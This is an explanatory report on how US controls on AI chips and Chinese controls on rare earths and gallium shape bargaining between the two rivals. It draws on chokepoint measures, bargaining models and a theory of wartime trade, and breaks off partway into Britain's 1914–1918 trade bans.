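# Trade between strategic rivals under mutual dependency and the durability of AI compute controls

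## What the United States and China can withhold from each other

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. Specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. Compute controls are government limits on who may obtain or rent advanced AI chips, or obtain the tools to design and make them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most capable of these chips and to much of the technology for making them.

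China has export controls of its own. Its refineries process about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, seventeen metallic elements, several of which are essential to strong magnets. Its plants also produce nearly all the world's gallium, a metal used in radio-frequency chips and power electronics. In 2023 Beijing began requiring licences to export gallium and the related metal germanium, and it has since added graphite, rare earths and magnet materials. The United States and China are therefore mutually dependent, since each needs something the other can withhold, though the two needs may be unequal. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call it "weaponized interdependence" when governments use control over central points in economic networks to coerce or watch others.

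By late 2026 both governments had suspended some of their newest export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, put off its Affiliates Rule until 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The rule would extend the restrictions on listed companies to firms they own by 50 percent or more. China suspended its ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports a similar pause for its October 2025 rare earth controls. Because these measures are suspended rather than revoked, their legal basis remains and either government can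 resume enforcement at short notice.

### What compute controls cover

Engineers design and check a chip with electronic design automation (EDA) software. A factory then prints the design onto a silicon wafer with lithography machines, the most advanced of which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that sits beside the processor, and a packaging step that joins the two. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records American restrictions at each of these stages, though not all of them lasted. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licences for EDA sales to China in May 2025 and dropped the requirement in July.

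Allen and Goldston divide the restrictions into four types in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025). List-based controls cover goods, software and technology that match a technical description. End-user controls restrict exports to organisations that BIS names on its Entity List, such as the Chinese technology company Huawei. End-use controls cover otherwise unrestricted goods that will be used for a particular purpose, such as a production line for advanced chips. Services controls require American citizens and companies to get a licence before they help with such a line, even when no controlled goods change hands.

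Any one of these controls leaves gaps. After October 2022, the American chip designer Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly slower chips that fell below the technical limits, and BIS extended the limits to more chips a year later.

Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting chips abroad, for example in Malaysia, and training models there without importing anything. BIS already required a licence to ship advanced chips to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever the shipment went. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that will provide such companies with large amounts of compute. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing capacity, and linked data centres count together, according to Morrison Foerster's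 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Recommender systems for shops and social media are exempt. The rule took effect even though the Affiliates Rule was still on hold.

### How the two legal systems work

An export licence is government permission, given case by case, to ship a controlled item. The government can grant, delay or refuse it. BIS reviews the item, destination, buyer and intended use, starting from a stated policy, which may be a presumption of denial.

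The starting point for licence review can matter as much as the control itself. In January 2026 BIS moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions in the Federal Register text include capping shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold to customers in the United States and requiring the buyer to screen remote users. The licence requirement stayed in place, but the expected flow of chips changed. Assessing how long a control lasts therefore requires looking at licensing practice as well as the rule.

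American export controls also apply to some goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made outside the United States can need an American licence if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. For example, a manufacturer in Taiwan that knows its wafers will end up in chips for Huawei needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship them if one of its major machines derives from the specified American technology. According to BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, testing equipment counts as major equipment, and the rule covers unfinished wafers. A version from December 2024 covers foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip. Since that includes any chip made with American machines, Allen and Goldston conclude that effectively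 every chip in the world qualifies.

China's licensing system is based on its Export Control Law and the State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls for Dual-Use Items* (2024), which covers items with both civilian and military uses. Exporters apply to China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) with the contract, a technical description and documents certifying the end user and end use. A single-item licence covers one shipment to one user within a year. A general licence covers repeated shipments for up to three years, but only exporters with a compliance system and fairly stable customers can apply for it. Customs will not release the goods without a licence. MOFCOM can also control items outside its standing list for two years at a time, extending the controls at most twice, and can ban exports to a named country with approval from higher authorities.

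The regulation gives MOFCOM 45 working days to decide on an application. Time spent on expert opinions or site visits does not count towards the limit, and no limit applies if a case goes up to the State Council, China's cabinet. The Canadian Trade Commissioner Service's *Understanding China's Export Control Law* warns companies that the ministry often exceeds its published timelines. A government can put considerable pressure on a foreign manufacturer through delay alone. The applications also give it useful information about who buys a material and what for.

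In October 2025 MOFCOM claimed authority over foreign-made products much like the authority the United States claims. CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths* describes a notice that applied Chinese controls to certain foreign-made products with more than 0.1 percent of controlled Chinese rare earth material by value, along with a Chinese foreign direct product rule. The notice is part of the package now suspended. China depends less on such rules than the United States does, because most of the world's rare earths are refined in China and it can stop them at its own ports.

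### When a dependence becomes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain that one country or firm dominates. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, sets three tests for a real one: a near monopoly, no short-term substitute, and greater harm to the target than to the country using the chokepoint.

A large market position often gives a country little leverage. The United States is the world's biggest importer, but it takes only about 13 percent of global imports, so a country shut out of the American market can still sell to most of the world. China supplied roughly three quarters of American medical masks in January 2020. When Beijing curbed exports, the United States faced shortages, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Canada sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States and cannot easily sell them elsewhere,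 but heavy tariffs on Canadian goods would also hurt American households, carmakers and refineries.

Rare earths pass all three tests. Fishman puts China's 2024 earnings from rare earth and magnet exports at about $3.4 billion. He compares this with an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30 percent of the US supply of neodymium, a rare earth, would cut US output by 2.2 percent, or more than $600 billion. The comparison leaves out the customers China would permanently lose and any US retaliation, but the gap is so wide that neither is likely to close it.

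The United States can withhold AI chips from China, though American chip companies lose revenue when they cannot sell there. Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the AI chip market and China has no equal substitute, but China also accounts for a third to a half of world demand for semiconductors of all kinds, according to Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) in *Chips & tokens at the fault lines*.

The table shows how much each country depends on the other. Most of the shares come from Akimitsu (2026), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain published in *Artificial Intelligence*, and the figures in years come from Natalucci and Rebucci. Substitution time is how long a cut-off buyer needs to find or build another source of comparable quality.

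| Input | Who controls it | Share of world market | Main uses | Estimated substitution time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software (EDA) | Mainly US firms, led by Synopsys and Cadence | 74% (top three firms) | Designing and checking chips | 5–10 years for China |
| AI chips | Nvidia (US), with manufacture in Taiwan | About 86% | Training and running AI models | No separate estimate |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Printing the most advanced chips | 5–10 years for China |
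| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 100% (three firms) | Supplying data to AI chips | No separate estimate |
| Rare earth refining | China | 90% | Magnets, electronics, weapons | At least 5 years |
| Rare earth magnets | China | No comparable figure | Vehicles, wind turbines, military systems | No short-term substitute |
| Gallium | China | 99% (primary, low purity) | Radio-frequency chips, power electronics | No estimate; needs new equipment at existing alumina plants |
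| Germanium | China | Dominant; no comparable figure | Infrared optics, optical fibre | No estimate; recoverable as a by-product |

The times are analysts' judgements, and they vary widely. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that the United States could break China's hold on rare earths in two years, while Fishman notes that a typical rare earth mine takes nine years to reach production. Part of the disagreement is about the goal. Full independence would take a long time, but Fishman thinks the United States needs only enough alternative supply to end the monopoly. He also judges America's strongest chokepoints much harder to overcome than China's, because refining rare earths is dirty and expensive but technically feasible. The figures in the table point the same way, but "5–10 years" and "at least 5" are too close to be strong evidence.

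### Measuring concentration

Akimitsu puts the whole chain on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. It is the sum of the squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

The index is 2,500 for four firms that each hold a quarter of the market (10,000 × 4 × 0.25²) and 10,000 for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

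Public debate about AI monopolies seldom covers the machines and raw materials, where concentration is highest. AI models, measured by usage, have a concentration score of about 1,150, compared with 1,410 for cloud computing, 2,030 for design software and 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging of AI chips and rare earth processing each score 8,100, gallium scores 9,804 and EUV lithography scores about 10,000.

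Each score is a lower bound because Akimitsu leaves small unnamed suppliers out of the squaring, and both figures of 8,100 are 90 percent squared. The index counts firms at the chip stages but countries at the mineral stages, which understates how much leverage a government has over design software. If one government can license all three leading software suppliers, their joint 74 percent acts as a single share, and the index rises from 2,030 to about 5,500. The index also doesn't measure how long a dominant position would last, so China's position in masks would have scored high too.

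China's dominance in minerals is only partly geological. It has 52 percent of the world's rare earth reserves, but 69 percent of the mining and 90 percent of the processing. Refiners recover gallium as a by-product of making alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supply appeared. Other countries can therefore rebuild supply, but a private firm that tries has to expect China to undercut it.

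### Why a cheap input can stop an expensive product

Gallium can be an effective weapon even though it is a negligible part of the cost of a chip. Akimitsu explains this using an input's cost share, which is its price times the quantity used, divided by the total cost of the product. A small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by that percentage times the cost share. Suppose an input makes up a thousandth of a product's cost. If its price triples and the maker uses as much as before, the product costs 0.2 percent more, which hardly anyone notices. But if the maker cannot get the input at all, it cannot make the product.

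Manufacturers that use rare earth magnets risk far more from losing supply than from paying a higher price. In 2025 Ford temporarily closed the plant that makes its Explorer after running short of the magnets, which cost very little compared with a car. Manufacturers cannot simply substitute ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, because they are about a tenth as strong. Since rare earth magnets add little to the cost of each product, manufacturers could afford to stockpile them as a defence, provided they start before supply is cut off.

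A developer cut off from the best AI chips can still train models on older, slower or stockpiled ones, whereas a missing magnet stops an assembly line. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023. China's rare earth controls of April 2025 began to disrupt American supply chains within weeks, while the chip controls are meant to hold China back over years. Natalucci and Rebucci point out that rare earths give China no direct leverage over the firms at the core of America's technological lead. Shortages instead hurt carmakers, arms manufacturers and other industries, which then have a reason to want a settlement that may include chips.

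### The allies' share of American leverage

Foreign companies hold much of the apparent American leverage over chips. ASML is Dutch, and its EUV machines depend on optics and lasers from the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf. Japan's Shin-Etsu Chemical, SUMCO and Tokyo Electron lead in materials and wafer-processing equipment. Taiwan makes 92 percent of leading-edge logic chips, and Taiwan's TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced packaging. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung dominate memory. American firms lead in chip design and design software, but foreign firms control the stages of the chip supply chain with the highest concentration scores.

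Washington can compel these companies or persuade their governments. It compels them through the foreign direct product rule, which works because every modern chip depends at some stage on American design software or tools. The rule also gives foreign suppliers a reason to remove American content where they can. Washington also reportedly persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to agree to controls on chipmaking equipment. Allen and Goldston find that allied governments often have no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule or the Entity List, but that most could restrict advanced chips and equipment if they chose to. These governments differ in their willingness to impose restrictions and their capacity to enforce them.

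Fishman argues that unilateral American measures are usually strong enough on their own. This argument is convincing for financial sanctions, where the chokepoint is the dollar, but much less so for chips. An American official told Reuters after October 2022 that the chip controls would lose effectiveness over time unless other countries joined.

Beijing can also put pressure on the governments that Washington wants to follow its controls, and Chinese officials have repeatedly threatened countries that consider doing so. A Dutch or Korean manufacturer may need an American licence to sell to China and, if the October 2025 notice comes back into force, a Chinese licence to sell products with traces of Chinese rare earths to anyone else. The Dutch and Korean governments have their own exports to protect, and no bargain between Washington and Beijing over chipmaking equipment or memory will last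 long without their cooperation.

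## What bargaining theory predicts when each side can cut the other off

The modern study of trade as a source of power begins with the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examines Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours in eastern and south-eastern Europe. Germany bought a large share of these countries' exports, while each of them mattered little to Germany, so a break in trade would hurt them much more. Hirschman concluded that Germany could turn this difference into political influence, even without a plan to do so, because the same potential exists in ordinary trade between any big country and a small one.

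Hirschman called this the influence effect. He also described a defensive supply effect, in which a country can use trade to stockpile what it will need and to shift its purchases towards reliable partners. Barry Eichengreen, in an article for interest.co.nz, sees the supply effect in today's rare earth stockpiles and the push for self-sufficiency in semiconductors.

Much of the later theory is about why the country with less to lose from a cutoff often can't use that advantage to win concessions, even though Hirschman assumed it could.

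### From dependence to influence

In *Power and interdependence*, Keohane and Nye (2012, first published 1977) distinguish sensitivity from vulnerability, which Hirschman had treated as one thing. Sensitivity is how quickly and how badly a change in one country hurts another before anyone adjusts. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after the country has had time to find alternatives. American dependence on Chinese medical masks in 2020 combined high sensitivity with low vulnerability.

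American manufacturers are very sensitive to a loss of rare earth magnets, China's main chokepoint. Chinese AI developers are less sensitive to a loss of new chips, America's main chokepoint, but they may be more vulnerable over five or ten years. China's leverage is therefore greatest in a short crisis and America's in a long one. Keohane and Nye also warn that economic pressure can provoke a military response from a vulnerable country, as it did from Japan in 1941.

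Even a large and lasting advantage in trade bargaining may not win political concessions. Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, used bargaining theory to show why. Suppose that trade between two countries creates gains worth 100, and the less dependent country gets 70 because it has better alternatives. If it then wants its partner to leave a military alliance, threatening to stop trading won't help, because its share of 70 already reflects that threat. It has to give up part of the 70 in exchange.

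Such a deal happens only if it leaves both sides better off than a bargain over trade alone. If the partner wants at least 25 to leave the alliance and the stronger country would give at most 20, there is no deal, however lopsided the trade. If those two numbers were swapped, they would reach a deal even if the dependence ran the other way.

Wagner's argument has less force for rare earths than for most goods, because China has not already used its bargaining advantage to get a higher price. Its export earnings from rare earths are tiny compared with what a serious shortage would cost the United States. Wagner allows for a similar situation in a note on oil, writing that a foreign supplier's bargaining power may exceed its market power when buyers face a sudden interruption in supply.

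By this argument, a government under pressure will concede whatever it values least relative to its rival. If Washington regards its limits on the best AI chips as vital, it will first offer to lower tariffs or repeal a minor rule, and Beijing may well accept.

### Why rivals threaten more and concede less

United Nations sanctions after the 1990 invasion of Kuwait cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, but Saddam Hussein did not give up any Kuwaiti territory. Much milder pressure worked a year later, when the United States held back $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop it from building settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused to freeze construction and lost the 1992 election, and the next government agreed to the American terms.

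*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) opens with these two cases and attributes the difference between them to how much future conflict each government expects. A government that concedes to a rival gives up what was demanded and also enters the next dispute with a weaker position and a reputation for backing down. An ally loses less by conceding because it expects few such disputes.

The same expectations make rivals more willing to threaten each other. A government will accept considerable damage to its own economy if a stalemate also weakens a country it expects to fight again, but it will threaten an ally only when the ally would lose far more than it would. Drezner therefore predicts significant concessions between allies when the gap in costs is large and no threat when the gap is small. Between rivals, he predicts moderate concessions when the gap is large and minor ones when it is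 small.

The United States and China are rivals, and because each controls chokepoints, a cutoff may cost them similar amounts. Drezner's account predicts that they will threaten each other often, at a cost to themselves, and gain little. But his model assumes that one country makes threats and the other receives them, while the United States and China each do both, sometimes in the same week.

### Chokepoints and the incentive to escape them

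Hirschman, Wagner and Drezner all treat dependence as a relation between two countries. Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) looks instead at the structure of whole networks. Banks, internet companies and manufacturers tend to gather around a few hubs, because a hub becomes more useful as more people use it. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

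The government also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub. The United States and its allies could use SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments, both to spy on other countries and to cut them off. On the internet, the United States could spy on a vast scale but lacked the domestic institutions to make its technology companies cut other countries off. The European Union has long hosted important financial hubs but has no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office. China's 2024 licensing rules gave MOFCOM much of this legal and administrative capacity for minerals.

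Keohane and Nye expected such advantages to fade as new connections evened out the network. Farrell and Newman think that hubs reinforce themselves in the short to medium term, because nobody wants to leave a system that everyone else still uses. Their argument is convincing for payments, and fairly convincing for chip design software, which engineers train on and factories build their processes around. It fits metals less well. A carmaker gains little from other carmakers buying Chinese magnets, apart from the lower prices that come with scale. If buyers decide to pay more for another source, China's hold on refining could weaken faster than America's hold on payments.

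Farrell and Newman expect targets to try to escape in any case. In their account, the American decision in 2018 to cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its whole reliance on foreign chips.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model this reaction mathematically. A hegemon, meaning a dominant country whose inputs others need, makes a demand and threatens to cut off anyone who refuses. Let V be what a foreign firm earns with access to the inputs, V₀ what it earns without them, and T the cost of the demand. The firm accepts only if:

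V − T ≥ V₀

The hegemon can demand at most V − V₀, where V is what the firm earns with access and V₀ is what it earns without. If a firm earns 100 with access and 60 without, the limit is 40. The hegemon wants to widen this gap, for instance by selling cheaply so that foreign alternatives never grow. The firm's own government wants to narrow it by raising V₀. If it subsidises a domestic supplier until the firm could earn 75 without access, the hegemon can demand only 25.

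In the simplest version of the model, the hegemon always takes the whole gap. The foreign country then ends up with V₀ whether or not it uses the hegemon's inputs, so it bars them and builds up its own supplier. Every country does the same, and all of them lose the gains from sharing one system. Each departure can also make others more likely to leave, which Clayton and colleagues call a "fragmentation doom loop". They describe the complete break-up as a stark result of simple assumptions, and their general model produces only a tendency toward it.

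Their most practical finding is that power grows disproportionately as a supplier approaches total control. A supplier with 95 percent of an input has far more power than one with 85 percent, since another tenth of the market in other hands can be enough for a medium-sized country to hold out. A standard formula shows the effect. If firms combine inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily they can replace one with another, then losing suppliers with a share s of their spending multiplies the cost of the input by:

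(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (σ − 1))

With an elasticity of 5, chosen only for illustration, losing half the supply raises the cost by about 19 percent. Losing 85 percent raises it by 61 percent, and losing 95 percent by 111 percent. The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand without raising prices, so a real cutoff would raise the cost more. But the results support Fishman's view that the United States can end most of China's leverage over rare earths without replacing all of its Chinese supply.

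A hegemon that wants to keep its customers can gain by limiting its demands. If it could bind itself to take only 10 of the firm's 100, the firm would keep 90, and the firm's government would have much less reason to push the firm towards a domestic supplier. Clayton and colleagues interpret international organisations such as the World Trade Organization partly as ways to make such a promise. They suggest that weaker commitment to the old rules, under both Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, helps explain the recent surge in economic threats.

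Their model, however, has only one hegemon and does not cover competition among several. It explains why a third country such as South Korea might want to depend less on both Washington and Beijing, but not what happens when the target has a chokepoint of its own.

### A model of mutual cutoffs

Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, models losses on both sides. He built the model to calculate how much secure supply a country needs to prevent a rival from blackmailing it, but it also gives the clearest account of bargaining under mutual dependency.

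One country threatens a trade crisis to get a concession from another. Call the country under threat A and its rival B, and let their losses from the crisis be L(A) and L(B). A settlement ends the crisis at once, and A hands over a concession worth x. A is then better off than in the crisis by L(A) − x, and B by L(B) + x. Kranz uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of these two gains. When both sides bargain equally well, the product is highest where the gains are equal, so:

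x = ½ (L(A) − L(B))

A concedes only if its own loss is larger than its rival's.

Suppose A would lose 30 from a cutoff and B would lose 20. A concedes (30 − 20) / 2 = 5. Both governments end up 25 better off than they would be after a cutoff, because A loses 5 instead of 30 and B gains 5 instead of losing 20. If A builds a stockpile that reduces its loss from a cutoff to 18, the formula gives (18 − 20) / 2 = −1. B then has nothing to gain from a threat, and if A starts the dispute, B concedes 1. The stockpile reduces A's loss by 12 and moves the settlement by half that amount, or 6, in A's favor.

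The size of the concession depends on the difference between the two sides' losses, and the total determines how much damage is done if talks fail. If the losses were 130 and 120, A would still concede only 5, but failure to settle would be far more destructive. A government that finds new ways to hurt its rival therefore gets no better terms if the rival becomes able to inflict equal additional losses.

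The losses in the model are political pressure rather than money. Kranz builds them up from several parts:

- **Shortages.** Each missing product counts according to its political weight, which can be far greater than its share of spending. Magnets are an obvious case.
- **Other suppliers.** A's loss is smaller if third countries keep delivering. Kranz has A assume that third countries also keep supplying B, because A can't be sure they will stop.
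- **Lost customers.** A crisis also hurts exporters. American chip sales to China give Washington leverage if China can't replace the chips, but they reduce it if American companies can't replace the customers.
- **Resistance to blackmail.** Kranz assumes a norm against giving in, under which the public tolerates some shortage before blaming its government.

The last of these can decide the outcome. Suppose A normally uses 100 units and a crisis leaves it with 70, the loss of 30 described above. If the public tolerates a 10 percent shortfall, the political loss is only 20, and A concedes nothing. Kranz treats this tolerance and secure supply as substitutes, so a country with more of one needs less of the other.

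Drezner's point about rivals changes the numbers in the original example. If both sides expect every concession to count double, because it also shifts the next dispute, A's gain from settling becomes 30 − 2x and B's becomes 20 + 2x. The gains are equal when x is 2.5, so the same pressure produces half the concession it did before.

### A chokepoint that loses value

Kranz models a single crisis that occurs after companies have settled into their trading patterns. Real chokepoints weaken as buyers find other sources, which changes the incentives. Suppose B's chokepoint is minerals, A opens new mines and refineries each year, and each concession lasts only a year before the two countries bargain again. B's loss from a crisis stays at 20. In the middle columns of the table, A's loss falls by 6 a year whatever B does. In the right-hand columns, a threat in the first year leads A to build twice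 as fast.

| Year | A's loss, steady decline | Outcome | A's loss, faster building after a threat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | A concedes 5 | 30 | A concedes 5 |
| 2 | 24 | A concedes 2 | 18 | B concedes 1 |
| 3 | 18 | B concedes 1 | 6 | B concedes 7 |

With a steady decline, B should use its chokepoint immediately. It then collects 7 in the first two years and concedes 1 in the third, for a net gain of 6. If it waits until the third year, it collects nothing and still concedes 1.

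With the faster decline, B loses by threatening early. It collects 5 and then gives back 8, a net loss of 3, whereas saying nothing would have meant conceding only 1 in the third year. A government therefore has reason to act early if a decline is coming anyway, but reason to hold back to the extent that the threat itself would cause further decline. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that a government can easily get wrong.

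A lasting bargain could in principle spare both sides all this, but it faces a commitment problem because neither side can bind itself not to exploit a later advantage. Suppose A's loss eventually levels off at 10, so that it could demand 5 from B every year. A might promise in the first year never to do so, but B can foresee that keeping the promise will later mean A giving up 5 a year, and that no court can enforce it.

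B also can't credibly promise never to cut off supplies if A stops building mines, because A's loss from a cutoff would stay at 30 and B could demand 5 whenever it liked. A therefore has good reason to keep building whatever B says, which gives B good reason to act before the mines are finished.

A could also buy B off by making many years' worth of concessions at once. That is hard to arrange between governments, but it suggests that a country with a fading chokepoint should prefer machines that have already arrived to a promise to license future exports, because the other side can't take the machines back.

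Suspending a control rather than revoking it partly solves the problem, because each government keeps the means to punish the other for breaking the deal. But the arrangement lasts only while both threats still work, so it needs frequent renewal.

America's leverage over chips is weakening too, as Chinese companies build their own chips and tools. If the losses each side would suffer from a cutoff fall at the same rate, the settlement in the model never changes. Otherwise, how it changes depends on whose leverage fades faster, and estimates of substitution time are too rough to determine which side that is. Officials in both capitals could believe their own leverage is fading faster, which would give both sides a reason to act early.

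### Economic "mutually assured destruction"

Natalucci and Rebucci think the result is a kind of deterrence. They apply the Cold War idea of mutually assured destruction to chips and rare earths. Under that idea, two nuclear powers avoid war because neither could survive the other's retaliation. The two sides need not be equally strong, as long as the weaker one can do more harm than the stronger one is willing to bear.

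Natalucci and Rebucci make three predictions and contrast them with what they would expect if only the United States could coerce the other. First, both countries escalate and show that they can retaliate on a similar scale. If only the United States had that power, it would escalate and China would give way. Second, both stand down before they fully decouple but keep their controls ready for use. Under American dominance, China's retaliation would be only symbolic. Third, companies worry about Chinese export controls as well as American ones, which Natalucci and Rebucci check by counting mentions in earnings calls.

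They expect several years of "unstable stability", in which flare-ups de-escalate but never lead to a settlement. The balance would break down if the United States no longer needed Chinese rare earths or if China could make chips as good as the West's. Until then, they expect the two governments to compete in less dangerous ways, over standards, subsidies, talent and the loyalty of third countries.

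The first two predictions describe 2025 reasonably well, but this is not much of a test, because Natalucci and Rebucci published in August 2026 and checked them against events that had already happened. Disputes after that date will be more informative. The contrast with a single hegemon also makes their theory look somewhat better than it should, because hardly anyone who had watched China's mineral controls grow since 2023 still thought its retaliation was symbolic.

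The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on the point that matters most for durability, which is that a government can restrict trade in small steps. It can delay a few export licences, ban one company, or approve enough magnets to keep factories open but not enough for them to stockpile. Threatening a complete cutoff in reply to a slow licence would be disproportionate and hard to believe, so the threat of full retaliation deters full cutoffs but not small ones. Nuclear strategists noticed something similar in the Cold War, when the balance of terror seemed to make smaller wars safer to fight, but economic weapons offer a much wider range of smaller options.

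Threatening to use a chokepoint also weakens it, whereas a nuclear missile remains just as destructive after a government has threatened to launch it. Every threat gives buyers a reason to pay for another source, and on Clayton and colleagues' account even a modest alternative takes away a good part of the chokepoint's power. A country that uses its chokepoint too often can therefore lose it as a deterrent.

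Economic retaliation can also be slower than nuclear retaliation, which would follow within minutes. A cutoff of advanced chips works too slowly to counter a sudden shortage of magnets, so the United States may have to reply with something else, such as tariffs or a cutoff of design software.

Part of the analogy with nuclear strategy is still useful. When a complete break would cause large losses on both sides, both governments want to avoid it, and when those losses would be similar, neither can gain much by threatening it. Kranz's formula gives the same result without any reference to nuclear strategy. But particular controls may not last, because mutual vulnerability makes a total cutoff less likely while also turning each control into something to bargain with.

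### What the models leave out, and what they predict

These models depend on losses that nobody can observe. If A concedes, an analyst can always say afterwards that A must have expected to lose more. A fair test needs evidence from before the settlement, such as stockpile sizes, factory closures or the supplier's market share.

The simplest models also do not easily explain why anyone carries out a threat. If both governments know how much each would lose from a cutoff, they should settle at once and avoid the damage. Wagner notes that bargaining theorists attribute ordinary haggling to incomplete information. A short cutoff may therefore be a way to find out how much loss the other side can tolerate, but governments can draw the wrong conclusion from it.

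The models also simplify by treating each country as a single decision-maker. Nvidia, American carmakers and the Pentagon want different things from a deal with China, and the Dutch government has its own view of what ASML should sell. The models also leave out how quickly a rival could turn chips or magnets into military strength, which is central to Mariya Grinberg's theory of wartime trade. A government might refuse a deal that looks good by Kranz's calculation because the goods would make its rival more dangerous.

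With those limits in mind, the theories yield five predictions that the record can confirm or refute:

1. The side that expects the larger loss gives way, and it concedes less once it has stockpiles or other suppliers. A big concession from the side with clearly less to lose would count against Kranz's model.
2. The two rivals threaten each other often and concede little, beginning with what they value least. Washington should give up tariffs and recent rules well before its limits on EUV machines or the most capable chips.
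3. Deals suspend controls far more often than they revoke them, and the deals need repeated renewal. A binding treaty, or the repeal of a major control by both sides, would suggest that the commitment problem is less serious than it looks.
4. Buyers move away from a chokepoint faster after a government uses it, and leverage drops sharply once a second supplier of even modest size appears. If a dominant supplier's share barely moves in the years after a cutoff, governments can use chokepoints more freely than the theory implies.
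5. A government that expects its chokepoint to fade anyway uses it early and asks for benefits that the other side can't take back. Long restraint by a government that knows its leverage is slipping would be evidence against this.

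## Trade between enemies in wartime

Britain went to war with Germany in August 1914, but some trade with its enemies remained legal until 1 October 1918, six weeks before the armistice. For the first six months British merchants could sell hemp, flax and tallow to Germany through neutral countries, and the government licensed imports of German dyes. Mariya Grinberg's *Trade in War* (2025) explains why governments allow some of this trade and ban the rest.

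A government has its strongest reasons to cut off trade with a rival when the two are at war. Any trade it still allows is therefore likely to be trade it can't do without, or trade it thinks won't help the enemy in time to affect the war.

### How a government decides what to ban

In Grinberg's theory, a government at war decides product by product whether to trade with the enemy, weighing the military danger of each sale or purchase against what the country would lose without it.

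The danger of trading with an enemy depends on conversion time, which is how long the enemy needs to turn a traded good into military strength. This includes the time to agree a purchase, transport the goods and manufacture whatever the army will use. When private firms trade, it also includes the time the enemy's government needs to tax them and buy arms with the money. A besieging army can use gunpowder almost at once, while raw gemstones take far longer to convert because a jeweller must first set and export them. Stockpiles lengthen the conversion time, because an army with a month's supply of gunpowder gains little from more until that runs out.

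The cost depends on how much revenue the government would permanently lose. That loss is small if the country's companies can find another supplier or customer, but large if a major industry needs an input that only the enemy makes, because the government then loses the tax it collects at every later stage of production.

The government compares both with the war it expects to fight. Let c be a product's conversion time, L the expected length of the war, r the revenue lost by ending the trade, and S the most revenue the government is willing to sacrifice. S rises as the war becomes a greater threat to the country's survival. The government bans the product only if:

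c < L and r < S

That leaves a single combination in which it bans the trade:

| | Enemy can use it before the war ends | Enemy can't use it in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Losing the trade would cost a lot** | Trade, to protect long-term security | Trade, for both reasons |
| **Losing the trade would cost little** | Ban | Trade, because it doesn't help the enemy in this war |

Suppose the enemy needs four months to make uniforms from cloth and get them to the front, or eight months if it starts with raw cotton, and neither sale earns the seller much. A government that expects a six-month war bans the cloth and keeps selling the cotton. If it later expects the war to last another year, it bans both.

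In Grinberg's theory, governments give little weight to what the enemy earns from trade, because money that arrives after the war can't affect its outcome. Bargaining models give the rival's losses much more weight. They differ because Grinberg assumes that economic pressure works slowly. If a cutoff could force an enemy to settle within weeks, a government might ban even goods with no military use.

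### The British bans of 1914 to 1918

Britain in the First World War is meant to be a hard test of the theory, because conventional wisdom holds that governments fighting for survival stop trading with the enemy. Grinberg uses the records of the Committee on Trading with the Enemy, set up in 1911, and the export bans that the government published in the *London Gazette*. Her data cover 2,714 product descriptions. For 966 of them, the government at some point specifically banned exports to the enemy or its neighbours.

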